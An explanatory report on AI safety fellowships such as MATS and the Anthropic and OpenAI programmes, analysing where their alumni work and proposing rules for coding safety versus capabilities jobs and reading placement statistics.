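# Where graduates of AI safety training programmes work, and what it means when frontier labs hire them

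## Safety programmes, frontier labs and the jobs between them

AI safety programmes are courses, fellowships and mentorship schemes that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Those risks include misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, and models pursuing goals their developers never intended. Alignment is the work of making models behave as people want.

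MATS, which operates in Berkeley and London, is the largest research fellowship in AI safety. Stanford students started it in late 2021, and in 2026 it reported that 631 people had completed the programme. Many alumni of MATS and similar schemes take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who care about AI risk disagree sharply over whether those jobs are a success for the programmes, partly because the labs hire for very different kinds of work.

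### Safety roles and capabilities roles

A safety role is a job whose main task is to make AI systems safer or to measure their dangers, and a capabilities role is one whose main task is to make them more powerful or more useful. The distinction depends on the task, not the employer, so a researcher at OpenAI who tests whether a model would help with a bioweapon holds a safety role, while an engineer at a ten-person start-up who makes training runs cheaper holds a capabilities role.

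In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours listed the lab jobs that it thinks can reduce the chance of a catastrophe: technical safety research and engineering, some governance research and advocacy, designing company rules for releasing models safely, and the information security that protects a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft. It thinks nearly all other lab jobs, including those in business, marketing and communications, mainly speed up the arrival of more powerful systems. Business, marketing and communications jobs do not exactly fit the definition of a capabilities role, but they help the company grow and so help pay for the next model.

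Anthropic has drawn a similar line through its own research. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company sorted its projects under three headings:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient or by improving reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
- Research on "alignment capabilities" develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless.
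- "Alignment science" checks whether those methods work and how far they can be trusted. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Work on "alignment capabilities" is hard to classify. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made models easier to steer and also far more useful as products. Anthropic maintained that it was still safety research, and anyone counting safety jobs has to decide whether to agree.

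The company said it does both kinds of work because its safety researchers need to study the strongest models, which its capabilities staff build. It argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods do not work on small models, and that researchers have to see how a method behaves as models grow. The argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that plenty of excellent interpretability research uses models somewhat behind the frontier. But he thought that work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one does need newer models.

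Labs also need safety staff because they sell their models. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and published the findings in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. The interviewees distinguished research jobs, which explore new safety ideas, from implementation jobs, which build those ideas into a product. Someone in an implementation job, which only a frontier lab can offer, has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

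### How a MATS fellowship runs

MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026 and now runs three a year. Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. In the first stage, they submit their background, some written answers and two referees, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Later stages vary by track. Applicants for empirical research take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment lasts three to five hours.

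MATS then matches applicants to streams within each track. A stream consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants rank the streams they would like to join. The mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the applicants. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers. For the winter 2027 cohort, applications closed on 6 September 2026, offers were due by mid-November, and the fellows start on 19 January.

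The main phase is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually exchange messages in between. They also have a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps when a project stalls and can advise on careers and job applications. Fellows get their projects in various ways. In Anthropic's stream, as described in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows try some of them out for about a week and state their preferences, and from the second week each works under the person who pitched their project. Fellows typically write a research plan and present their results at a symposium at the end.

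For summer 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of compute (paid use of chips and models for experiments), along with housing, food and travel. In summer 2026 the figures were $15,000 and $12,000, so the compute budget has doubled in a year. Technical fellows may get more, since MATS set a ceiling on compute for winter 2027 of $16,000 a month in technical streams and $8,000 a month in the others. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the programme's largest cohort to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

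Roughly three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on after the three-month main phase, for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Extensions pay $7,680 a month in the winter 2027 round. MATS awards them based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far, and has recently accepted about 80% of applicants. Extensions make up about 60% of the total time that fellows spend in the programme. A typical fellow therefore has nine months or more of supervised research experience before they need a job.

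That long acquaintance helps in the job search. Safety organisations are short of senior people who can supervise newcomers, and they have no time to spare for a bad hire. The people MATS interviewed said they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship serves as an extended trial, though some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

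A fellow whose mentor works at a frontier lab has someone inside a possible employer who can recommend them. MATS tells applicants to the Anthropic stream that its fellows often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. At a lab, fellows are most likely to find openings in safety research, since labs fill implementation jobs largely with engineers they already employ.

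### Other programmes

MATS sits towards the advanced end of a range of programmes. Roughly in order of how much time they ask for, the others include:

- BlueDot Impact teaches short online courses in technical AI safety and in AI governance, and many people begin there.
- AI Safety Camp brings volunteers together online, part time for about three months, in teams that each take on one project.
- SPAR, which the non-profit Kairos runs, pairs part-time researchers with mentors remotely for about three months.
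- ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to about 30 people at a time. It covers their costs but pays no stipend.
- ERA offers a full-time research fellowship of about two months in Cambridge, on technical and governance questions.
- Pivotal gives about 25 fellows nine weeks of mentored research in London, with extensions of up to six months for strong projects.
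- LASR Labs puts participants into teams of three or four, also in London, to write a research paper in 13 weeks on a stipend of £11,000.
- Astra is a full-time fellowship of three to six months at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses many safety organisations.

People often pass through several of these programmes. ARENA lists MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among its alumni's destinations, and Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among those of its alumni. A single researcher can therefore appear in the records of three or four programmes, each of which can cite the same eventual job.

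Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. The people accepted were probably strong candidates for research jobs already, so it is hard to tell how much of their later success came from the training.

### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up fellowships. Anthropic introduced its programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Since early 2025 more than 200 fellows have taken part, and the standard term is now four months. Anthropic researchers propose the projects and mentor the fellows, who each have about $15,000 a month for compute. The fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, and they aim to publish their findings.

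Anthropic's fellowship pays much more than MATS. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, while MATS's stipend for summer 2027 works out at $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals. Anthropic is open about using the fellowship to recruit. It looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, but doesn't promise anyone an offer. More than 35% of past fellows have since joined Anthropic to work on safety.

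The Anthropic fellowship now extends beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists tracks in AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems and performance, and economics and policy. In 2023, Anthropic itself gave making models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning as examples of capabilities research. A track's name doesn't establish what its fellows work on, but "Anthropic Fellow" on a CV no longer shows by itself that the person trained in safety.

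OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, compute and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and the company expects each to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which limits their contact with models and methods that outsiders cannot see. People claim such contact is the main advantage of working at a lab. Constellation provides desks for the fellows in Berkeley and also handles applications for Anthropic's programme.

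### Who pays and who teaches

The labs pay for their own fellowships, and philanthropy pays for most of the other programmes. MATS credits Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy with keeping its programme going. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team aims to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact and Constellation. They also include 80,000 Hours, so the same funder supports both the programmes and a leading source of advice on whether their graduates should work at a frontier lab.

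Lab employees do much of the teaching. MATS has had more than 100 mentors, and its list of their employers begins with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, followed by government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. LASR Labs' supervisors have tended to come from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and leading British universities. Donors pay for a fellow's time, a lab employee often directs the fellow's research, and the lab may then hire the fellow.

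When a graduate of a safety programme joins a frontier lab, a defender of the programmes can see a quick route for capable people to the place where safety work matters most, while a critic can see charitable money covering the recruitment and training costs of some of the richest companies in the world. Readers of an alumni record that says "now at Anthropic" can't tell from that entry alone which description is right. How can anyone tell whether a programme built to reduce AI risk is working when it supplies staff to the companies building AI?

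## Where alumni work: the published figures

In most counts, roughly 80% of fellowship alumni work in AI safety. The share at frontier labs is much less certain, because few sources report employers and roles separately. MATS's main survey, for instance, put a safety researcher at Anthropic in the same category as one at a small non-profit.

MATS has published more figures than most programmes, but the widest count comes from an outside source, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. Some other programmes give a placement rate only in adverts or fundraising appeals. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, collects several of these rates, including figures from LASR Labs, BlueDot and the AI governance fellowship Talos.

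| Programme and source | Date | People | Method | In safety | In capabilities | At frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts (MATS) | Early to mid 2024 | 72 | Survey | 78% (49% employed, 29% independent) | 1.4% | Not given |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension (MATS) | December 2024 | 18 | Survey and interviews | 61% full-time, 22% partly | Not given | One person, outside safety |
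| MATS, alumni from before 2025 (Kidd) | Late 2025 | Not given | Not given | 80% | About 2%, counting frontier labs only | At most 22% in safety roles |
| MATS, alumni in general | 2026 | Not given | Longitudinal career data | Eight for each one in capabilities | One for each eight in safety | Not given |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | Probably 2025 | 647 | LinkedIn profiles | About 80% | Not given | 4.5% outside safety teams |
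| Anthropic's fellowship (Anthropic) | 2026 | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Not given | Over 35%, counting Anthropic only | Not given | Over 35% at Anthropic, in safety |
| LASR Labs (Thomas-Walters) | Cited in 2026 | Not given | Not given | 90% | Not given | Not given |
| Talos (Thomas-Walters) | Cited in 2026 | 83 | Not given | 70% (58 people) | Not given | Not given |
| BlueDot (Thomas-Walters) | Cited in 2026 | Not given | Not given | 25% in "impactful roles" | Not given | Not given |

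### How many work on safety

The 2024 survey covered MATS's first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received replies from 72 alumni, or 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS reported the two groups together as the 78% working on alignment, so over a third of that total were independent. The rest were a mixed group that included a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time.

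MATS also surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension, about five months after it ended. Eleven of them (61%) worked full-time on safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for a PhD. MATS said the unemployment was partly a failure of its own support for people leaving the programme. In a group of 18, the gap between 61% and the 78% found in the larger survey is three people. These alumni had also had less time to find work than most people in that survey.

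In late 2025 Kidd wrote in a fundraising appeal that 80% of MATS's alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety, and that 10% had founded a safety organisation or team. MATS had 446 alumni by then. Leaving out the newest alumni makes sense, since many would still have been on extensions or looking for work, but it also tends to raise the figure. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS dropped the restriction and said that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". The 80% figure is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with the group of alumni it covers. Kidd also doesn't say whether independent researchers count, as they did in 2024.

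Clay arrived at about 80% by a different method, using AI tools to extract people's career details and then judging for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. Most of those who did were at non-profits. Two readers said they were surprised the share was so high. Clay replied that he had worked quickly and without a formal definition, and he described the result as directional rather than conclusive.

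Clay's agreement with MATS is weaker evidence than it seems, because 218 of the 647 people in his sample came from MATS. The next largest groups came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with 118, and ERA, with 84. The sample also included people who were still in a fellowship, and 72 people (11%) had gone on to another fellowship after the one he was tracking, including 20% of those from ERA and 7% of those from MATS. Without a definition of "working in AI safety", it isn't clear how many of the 80% had jobs and how many were still training.

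The date of Clay's work is also uncertain. Thomas-Walters dates Clay's post to January 2024, but Clay compares his result with MATS's own analysis of its alumni, and MATS was still collecting survey replies in mid-2024. January 2026 seems more likely. Clay said he had built the dataset the previous summer, so his profiles probably date from 2025.

The highest figure comes from LASR Labs, which says that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". That could include people who took a safety job and later left it, whereas a placement rate counts only people who hold such a job at a given date. Thomas-Walters found the claim only in recruitment posts. Talos's figure of 58 out of 83 alumni appeared only in a donation appeal, but Talos does give the number of people behind its percentage.

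BlueDot says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define those roles. Its short courses would likely have a lower rate than a fellowship that rejects nearly all its applicants. ARENA publishes impact reports on its bootcamps. Thomas-Walters found that programmes that publish full reports, such as ARENA and MATS, tend to give more modest figures than the adverts do and to state their limitations.

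### How many work at frontier labs

One published figure for MATS, that 27% of its alumni were at frontier labs, turned out to be a mistake. It appeared in the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post that urged more people to start safety organisations. A commenter had once helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. They said their clearest effect on any participant was that the person became interested in AI safety and then left their job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd answered that very few MATS alumni had done anything similar, but also gave the 27% figure. The commenter replied that they would find it very alarming in Kidd's position.

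Kidd then corrected it. The 27% was the share of alumni working on safety, not of all alumni, who do that work at for-profit companies of any kind. About 80% of alumni work on safety, so the share of all alumni is about 22%. For-profit companies include the frontier labs but also start-ups such as Goodfire, which does interpretability research. The 22% is therefore an upper limit on the share of MATS alumni in safety roles at frontier labs, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

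Kidd estimated that a further 2% or so of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs, and said that very few worked at OpenAI in any role. On his figures, no more than about 24% of MATS alumni did safety or capabilities research at a frontier lab. That excludes any alumni in other roles at the labs, such as lawyers or salespeople.

In reply to a reader's question, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab outside its safety teams. He left out everyone explicitly on a safety team, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni the labs employ in total. It isn't a count of capabilities roles either, since information security staff, for example, may work outside the safety team.

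Lab jobs were hard to get in 2024, even for people mentors rated highly. According to MATS, mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort assessed 56 fellows and thought 41% of them could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. Most people in the spring 2024 extension, which followed that cohort, hoped to join a frontier lab. About five months after the extension, MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a lab and done so. One person had a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety. At least one other person who had aimed for a lab was unemployed.

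The mentors weren't necessarily wrong, because they were judging what fellows could achieve, and the labs may have had few openings. The follow-up could also easily have missed fellows who received a lab offer straight after the main programme, since they had less reason to take an extension. Still, the follow-up suggests that a MATS fellowship did not guarantee a lab job at the time.

Anthropic's own fellowship has a much stronger record, with over 35% of its past fellows having joined the company to work on safety. That is probably around 70 people, or fewer if the programme's total of more than 200 includes fellows who have yet to finish. Anthropic also states in an advert for the programme that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. The offer rate is a better measure of how many fellows the company wanted, because the joining rate leaves out anyone who declined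 an offer.

The 35% is one of the few figures that cover both the employer and the kind of work, although it relies on Anthropic's own view of which jobs are safety jobs. It can't serve as a benchmark for MATS or LASR Labs because Anthropic is hiring people its own staff have supervised for months, and because the figure leaves out fellows who took safety jobs elsewhere. Anthropic says many more fellows did so but gives no number.

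There appears to be no public breakdown of any programme's alumni by named lab. After the 2024 survey, a reader asked MATS what percentage of its alumni worked at labs in any role. MATS replied that safety staff at the labs had generally chosen the survey's alignment category, and that it was researching each person's employer separately and would share the results. Kidd's later figures cover either for-profit companies or frontier labs as a group, without separate numbers for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

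Lists of selected alumni can't fill the gap. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names employers for 27 of more than 200 fellows, and none of the 27 is at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. ERA chose whom to feature, so readers can infer little from the list about the other fellows. Such lists also go out of date. ERA's puts one woman under GovAI, but a profile on the same page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

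MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. An analysis of the replies includes a "frontier lab" column, but that column can't show the share who worked at a frontier lab. Its values range from 50% to 100% by cohort and average 81% across the 106 people it covers. By the same analysis, about 95% of those people were at AI safety organisations, so most would have to be counted in both groups. Nearly a third belonged to the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they were still in the programme or had barely left it. Kidd's figures from later that year also allow for less than a third as many people at frontier labs.

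The analysis doesn't make clear what the column measures, so the column isn't suitable to quote as a placement rate. In the accompanying overview, MATS (2026) warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and recommended using the survey only as an upper bound.

### How many work on capabilities

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said they worked in alignment and 1.4% on capabilities, which implies about 56 people in safety for each one in capabilities. In 2026, MATS reported a much lower ratio of 8 to 1, based on career data that follow alumni over time.

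Some of the gap may arise because the two ratios cover different groups. The later ratio is for people who are employed, which may exclude independent researchers. Excluding them from the 2024 ratio lowers it from 56:1 to 35:1. The 2024 ratio also depends on a single capabilities worker, since 1.4% of 72 people is one person. A second would have cut it to 28:1, and MATS knew of two others who had replied too late to be included in its statistics.

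Luck could explain the rest if independent researchers don't count, but it isn't a very good explanation if they do. The two groups had 57 people in 2024. If one in nine alumni in these groups really worked on capabilities, as 8:1 implies, a random sample of that size would include no more than one capabilities worker only about 1% of the time. Without independent researchers, the sample shrinks to 36 and the probability rises to about 8%. But the respondents weren't a random sample, and people who had gone into capabilities may have been less inclined to answer a survey from a safety programme.

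Some alumni may also have moved from safety to capabilities work since 2024, and later cohorts may differ from the first four. In the discussion of his post on founders, Kidd agreed that a growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about a fellow's research ability, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. Capabilities teams want much the same research skills. MATS has given only the overall ratio, and we would need it for each cohort and year to distinguish a change in the alumni from a change in the method.

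Kidd's 2025 estimate puts 80% of alumni in safety and about 2% in capabilities roles at frontier labs. That ratio of 40:1 seems to point the other way, but it leaves out capabilities roles elsewhere. If 80% of alumni were still in safety when MATS gave the 8:1 ratio, about 10% were in capabilities roles. Unless the share at frontier labs had risen sharply, most of those people must have worked elsewhere, such as at smaller AI companies or large technology firms. A critic who counted only the alumni at frontier labs would then miss most of the capabilities workers and include a larger number of safety researchers.

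Better figures may be coming. Responding to the audit by Thomas-Walters, Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated analysis of its impact. In September 2026 the programme advertised for someone to manage its alumni data, conceding in the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what to collect about fellows' careers and how often, consolidate the older records, and have randomly chosen, well-informed evaluators review the data.

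## Deciding which jobs count as safety work, and who is missing from the count

Whoever takes on MATS's alumni data will have to decide which jobs count as safety work and what to assume about alumni who don't reply. Either decision can change a placement rate by far more than the 12-percentage-point gap between MATS's 78% and LASR Labs' 90%.

### Employer, team and task

A job record can describe the employer, the team's purpose, or the person's daily work, and programmes often mix the three.

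The easiest fact to find about a graduate is their employer. In autumn 2025 MATS advertised that more than 200 of its alumni worked in safety and security at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and Redwood Research. That list mixes frontier labs with a government body and non-profits, so readers can't tell how many of these alumni work at a lab or what they do there.

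Knowing someone's team helps more, but a safety team can spend much of its time on general product work, and a pretraining team can include someone whose whole job is to make the model behave well. The person's task matters most and is the hardest to find out. One respondent to the 2024 survey told MATS that they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it. That is plainly a safety role, but an engineer who makes training runs faster could have the same job title.

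### Borderline jobs

Suppose someone describes their work as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Most people who work on it are trying to make models more capable, but the choice of text also affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. They found that discussion of AI in the training text contributes to misalignment, so a person who selects or writes that text may well be doing safety work.

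Anthropic has apparently adopted the idea. The forum post *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* reports that the company now trains on many documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in a morally difficult situation. Its author had recommended the method for a couple of years and was delighted by the news, so a more detached account would be useful. Either way, the word "pretraining" isn't enough to code a job as safety or capabilities work. Writing and testing those documents is safety work, making the training run cheaper is capabilities work, and people who split their week evenly between the two need a separate code.

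Post-training is everything a lab does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two people on a post-training team may edit the same code, one to reduce dangerous answers and the other to raise coding scores. The most practical test is which result each person has to improve. This test also works for the implementation jobs that MATS heard about from employers. Someone whose main responsibility is safety isn't doing capabilities work just because they also have to keep the model useful.

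Safety evaluations can also be hard to classify. Measuring the dangers of AI is part of the definition of a safety role, but a test that measures a dangerous ability can also be used to improve it. Kidd described a MATS paper, written with Anthropic's red team, in which an AI system in a simulated environment found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in real smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). The researchers had a safety role because they built the environment to measure a danger, but an engineer who used the same environment to train an AI system to hack better would have a capabilities role.

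Security staff who protect a model's weights from theft reduce a serious risk, but they don't make the model itself safer. 80,000 Hours counts their work among the lab jobs that can help prevent a catastrophe, and MATS's recent adverts give a single percentage for "safety/security". A separate code for security would let readers decide whether to count it as safety work. How evaluations and security are classified affects a fair number of people, since more than a third of recent MATS fellows trained in one of the two. In early 2026 Kidd put evaluations at about 27% of the programme and security at about 9%.

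Some start-ups build training environments and sell them to labs. An environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, that a model practises and is rewarded for completing. People who build environments like these have capabilities roles, even if the founders came from a safety programme and the company calls itself a safety company. They would have safety roles if their environments mainly taught models not to cheat or deceive.

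### Kidd's view that the line is blurred

Kidd doesn't think the effects of safety work can be separated from those of capabilities work, and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He said people like to compare capabilities research to a plane's engine and safety research to its steering, but better steering also makes people want a faster engine. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which showed people that they could get models to do what they wanted.

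The only exception he could imagine was a team of completely trusted people with enormous resources, working in secret until they deployed their system, and he thought that would be very difficult. He added that he wasn't trying to defend safety research that speeds up capabilities, and that he was undecided about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback had done so unnecessarily.

Kidd also publishes separate figures for alumni in safety and alumni in capabilities. This is consistent with his remark, which is about what the work leads to, because job codes record what people are trying to do. If we coded jobs by whether they had any effect on capabilities, we would have to label every safety researcher a capabilities researcher, and the count would be useless. The value of a safety job depends partly on how much safety research speeds up AI, which we can't learn from a job title.

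Some people would still prefer to classify jobs by their effect. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued that the people "going into capabilities" should include those whose alignment methods work on today's models but won't hold up for far more powerful ones. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument. Another commenter proposed something close to classifying jobs by employer, saying the best short test of a capacity-building programme was whether it mostly moves people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI.

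Both views are reasonable, but applying either one requires a forecast. Two people classifying the same CVs would get different totals if they disagreed about which alignment methods will last, or about how strongly a lab's incentives affect its staff. It is better to record the employer and the task separately, so that someone who thinks all lab work is harmful can count the jobs at labs.

### Rules for coding

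The following rules should let two people go through the same records and mostly agree:

1. Record the employer, the team and the main task in separate columns, and calculate the safety share from the task.
2. Treat the main task as whatever takes up more than half of the person's working time, and judge it by the result they have to improve.
3. Code an even split between safety and capabilities as "mixed", and count the person once.
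4. Give security, policy and field-building (running programmes such as MATS) their own codes, so that readers can add them to the safety total or leave them out.
5. Record separately whether the person has a job, does independent research, is studying or is in another programme.
6. Write "unknown" where the information runs out, and never turn a blank into a "no".

The third rule would have helped in 2024. MATS told a reader that some alumni on the labs' safety teams had ticked both the alignment and the capabilities boxes. One person could therefore be counted in both totals.

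The fifth rule matters because "working on safety" can describe different situations. MATS's examples of its alumni's work in 2024 included turning an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project at Imperial College London, starting a for-profit safety company, and working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, which is itself a safety programme. Independent research can also be a continuation of training. According to MATS, fellows in the spring 2024 extension had to secure their own funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another donor to AI safety work. A survey that year could count someone as an independent researcher while they were still in the programme and living on a grant.

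Two people should code the records without seeing each other's answers, and the programme should publish how often they disagreed.

### The same 100 people, coded three ways

An invented group of 100 alumni can illustrate how much the method matters. In the employer column, the coder counts every job at a frontier lab as a capabilities job, as a strict critic might.

| What they do | People | Coded by employer | Coded by team | Coded by task |
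|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a non-profit or government institute | 32 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Training environments at a start-up that calls itself a safety company | 6 | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Safety research on a lab's safety team | 16 | Capabilities | Safety | Safety |
| General post-training on a lab's safety team | 6 | Capabilities | Safety | Capabilities |
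| Improving model behaviour on a lab's pretraining team | 4 | Capabilities | Capabilities | Safety |
| Making training runs faster at a lab | 8 | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Protecting a lab's model weights | 4 | Capabilities | Security | Security |
| A PhD on AI safety in an ordinary computer science group | 10 | Neither | Neither | Safety |
| Unrelated work | 14 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
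| **Total in safety** | 100 | **38%** | **54%** | **62%** |
| **Total in capabilities** | 100 | **38%** | **18%** | **20%** |

The columns cover the same jobs, but the safety share rises from 38% when we code by employer to 62% when we code by team or task. The ratio of safety to capabilities jobs rises from 1:1 to about 3:1. A more generous coder might count all the labs as safety employers because they have safety teams, which would put 76% of the group in safety, twice the critic's share.

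Coding by team and coding by task give similar totals for capabilities (18 and 20), but they don't count all the same people. Coding by team misses the six who do general post-training on a safety team and wrongly includes the four who improve model behaviour on a pretraining team. The totals are similar only because those two groups happen to be close in size.

### The 2025 survey table

The table from MATS's 2025 alumni survey shows how badly employer categories can go wrong. It places about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs. Some of the overlap could be legitimate, for example if Anthropic was counted as a safety organisation. But the table also places all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension at frontier labs, even though MATS sent out the survey in the third quarter of 2025, when that extension had barely begun.

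The analyst's summary doesn't match the table either. It gives the share at safety organisations, non-profit or for-profit, as "50–80%+", depending on the cohort, but the lowest such share in the table is 83%. The range fits the frontier-lab column better, where the lowest figure is 50%, so someone may have mislabelled a column. Missing answers can't explain the high figures, because the analyst treated blanks as "no", which would have lowered both columns.

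It is also unclear who did the analysis or whether anyone at MATS checked this table. MATS's overview is dated 10 May 2026 but lists no author.

### The alumni who didn't answer

The 2024 survey got replies from 72 alumni, or 46% of those in its scope, so about 85 of roughly 157 didn't reply. MATS reported that 78% of the respondents, or 56 people, were working on alignment. If none of the other 85 were, the true share was 56 out of 157, or about 36%. If all of them were, it was 141 out of 157, or about 90%.

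The bounds for capabilities are just as far apart. The published total included one respondent who worked on capabilities. The share among all 157 alumni was therefore under 1% if none of the 85 missing alumni worked on capabilities, and about 55% if all of them did.

Both extremes are very unlikely, but milder assumptions also change the shares. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to work on safety, the safety share for the whole group would be about 57%. If just nine of the 85 missing alumni worked on capabilities, the capabilities share would rise from 1.4% to about 6%.

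Respondents were probably doing better on average than people who didn't answer, since those who had left the field may have been less likely to reply, but the survey can't measure the difference. Busy people in good jobs also ignore surveys, and some respondents were having a hard time. One had applied for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that their impact would be good. Another described their experience of MATS as slightly negative and said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety.

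Public profiles can narrow the range, because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer. MATS told a reader that information about where alumni work is usually public. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the number of people whose jobs are unknown divided by the size of the group. With 85 unknown out of 157, it is 54 percentage points. If a researcher found current jobs for 75 of the 85 on LinkedIn, personal websites and the author lists of papers, only ten would still be unknown, and the gap would fall to about 6 points.

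The LinkedIn count of nine fellowships didn't rely on replies. Its result of about 80% is rough, but it makes a figure as low as 36% hard to believe.

Profiles show where people work much more reliably than what they work on. They also go out of date, and some people leave them vague on purpose. The easiest solution is probably to look everyone up first, then write to the people whose job titles don't make their work clear. An alumnus who ignores a long survey about the value of MATS might still answer one question about what they work on.

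### How five capabilities workers became one

MATS first reported that 7% of its alumni were working on capabilities, and listed five people. It later corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person out of 72. The correction doesn't mean that MATS found four of the five were doing safety work.

Two of the five hadn't completed the programme before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey report's scope. The other three were within it, but two of them first answered the survey in September 2024, after MATS had frozen the data for its statistics, so MATS counted only one. It kept all three in its written list for transparency, and noted that adding the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%.

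MATS thought that figure would be misleading, because several other eligible alumni had also replied in September or later. The objection is fair, since adding only the two late capabilities workers would have made capabilities work look more common than it was. The best fix would be to include every late reply and recalculate all the percentages, but the correction doesn't include the numbers needed to do that.

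A count of one person can't support a precise rate. If we treat the 72 as a random sample from a large group, the 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 72 is roughly 0.2% to 7.5%, which includes all three published figures (1.4%, 4.1% and 7%). Using 3 out of 74 instead gives about 1.4% to 11%. These intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that capabilities workers were less inclined to reply. The survey shows that capabilities workers were a small minority of the people who answered, but we can't use it to choose between 1% and 7%.

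### When to count

A placement rate also depends on how long ago people finished. Of the 98 fellows in MATS's summer 2025 programme, 75 went on to an extension, so most of them would still have been at MATS if counted that autumn. MATS had 446 alumni in late 2025 and 631 in 2026, so nearly 30% of the people in an all-alumni rate for 2026 were recent additions.

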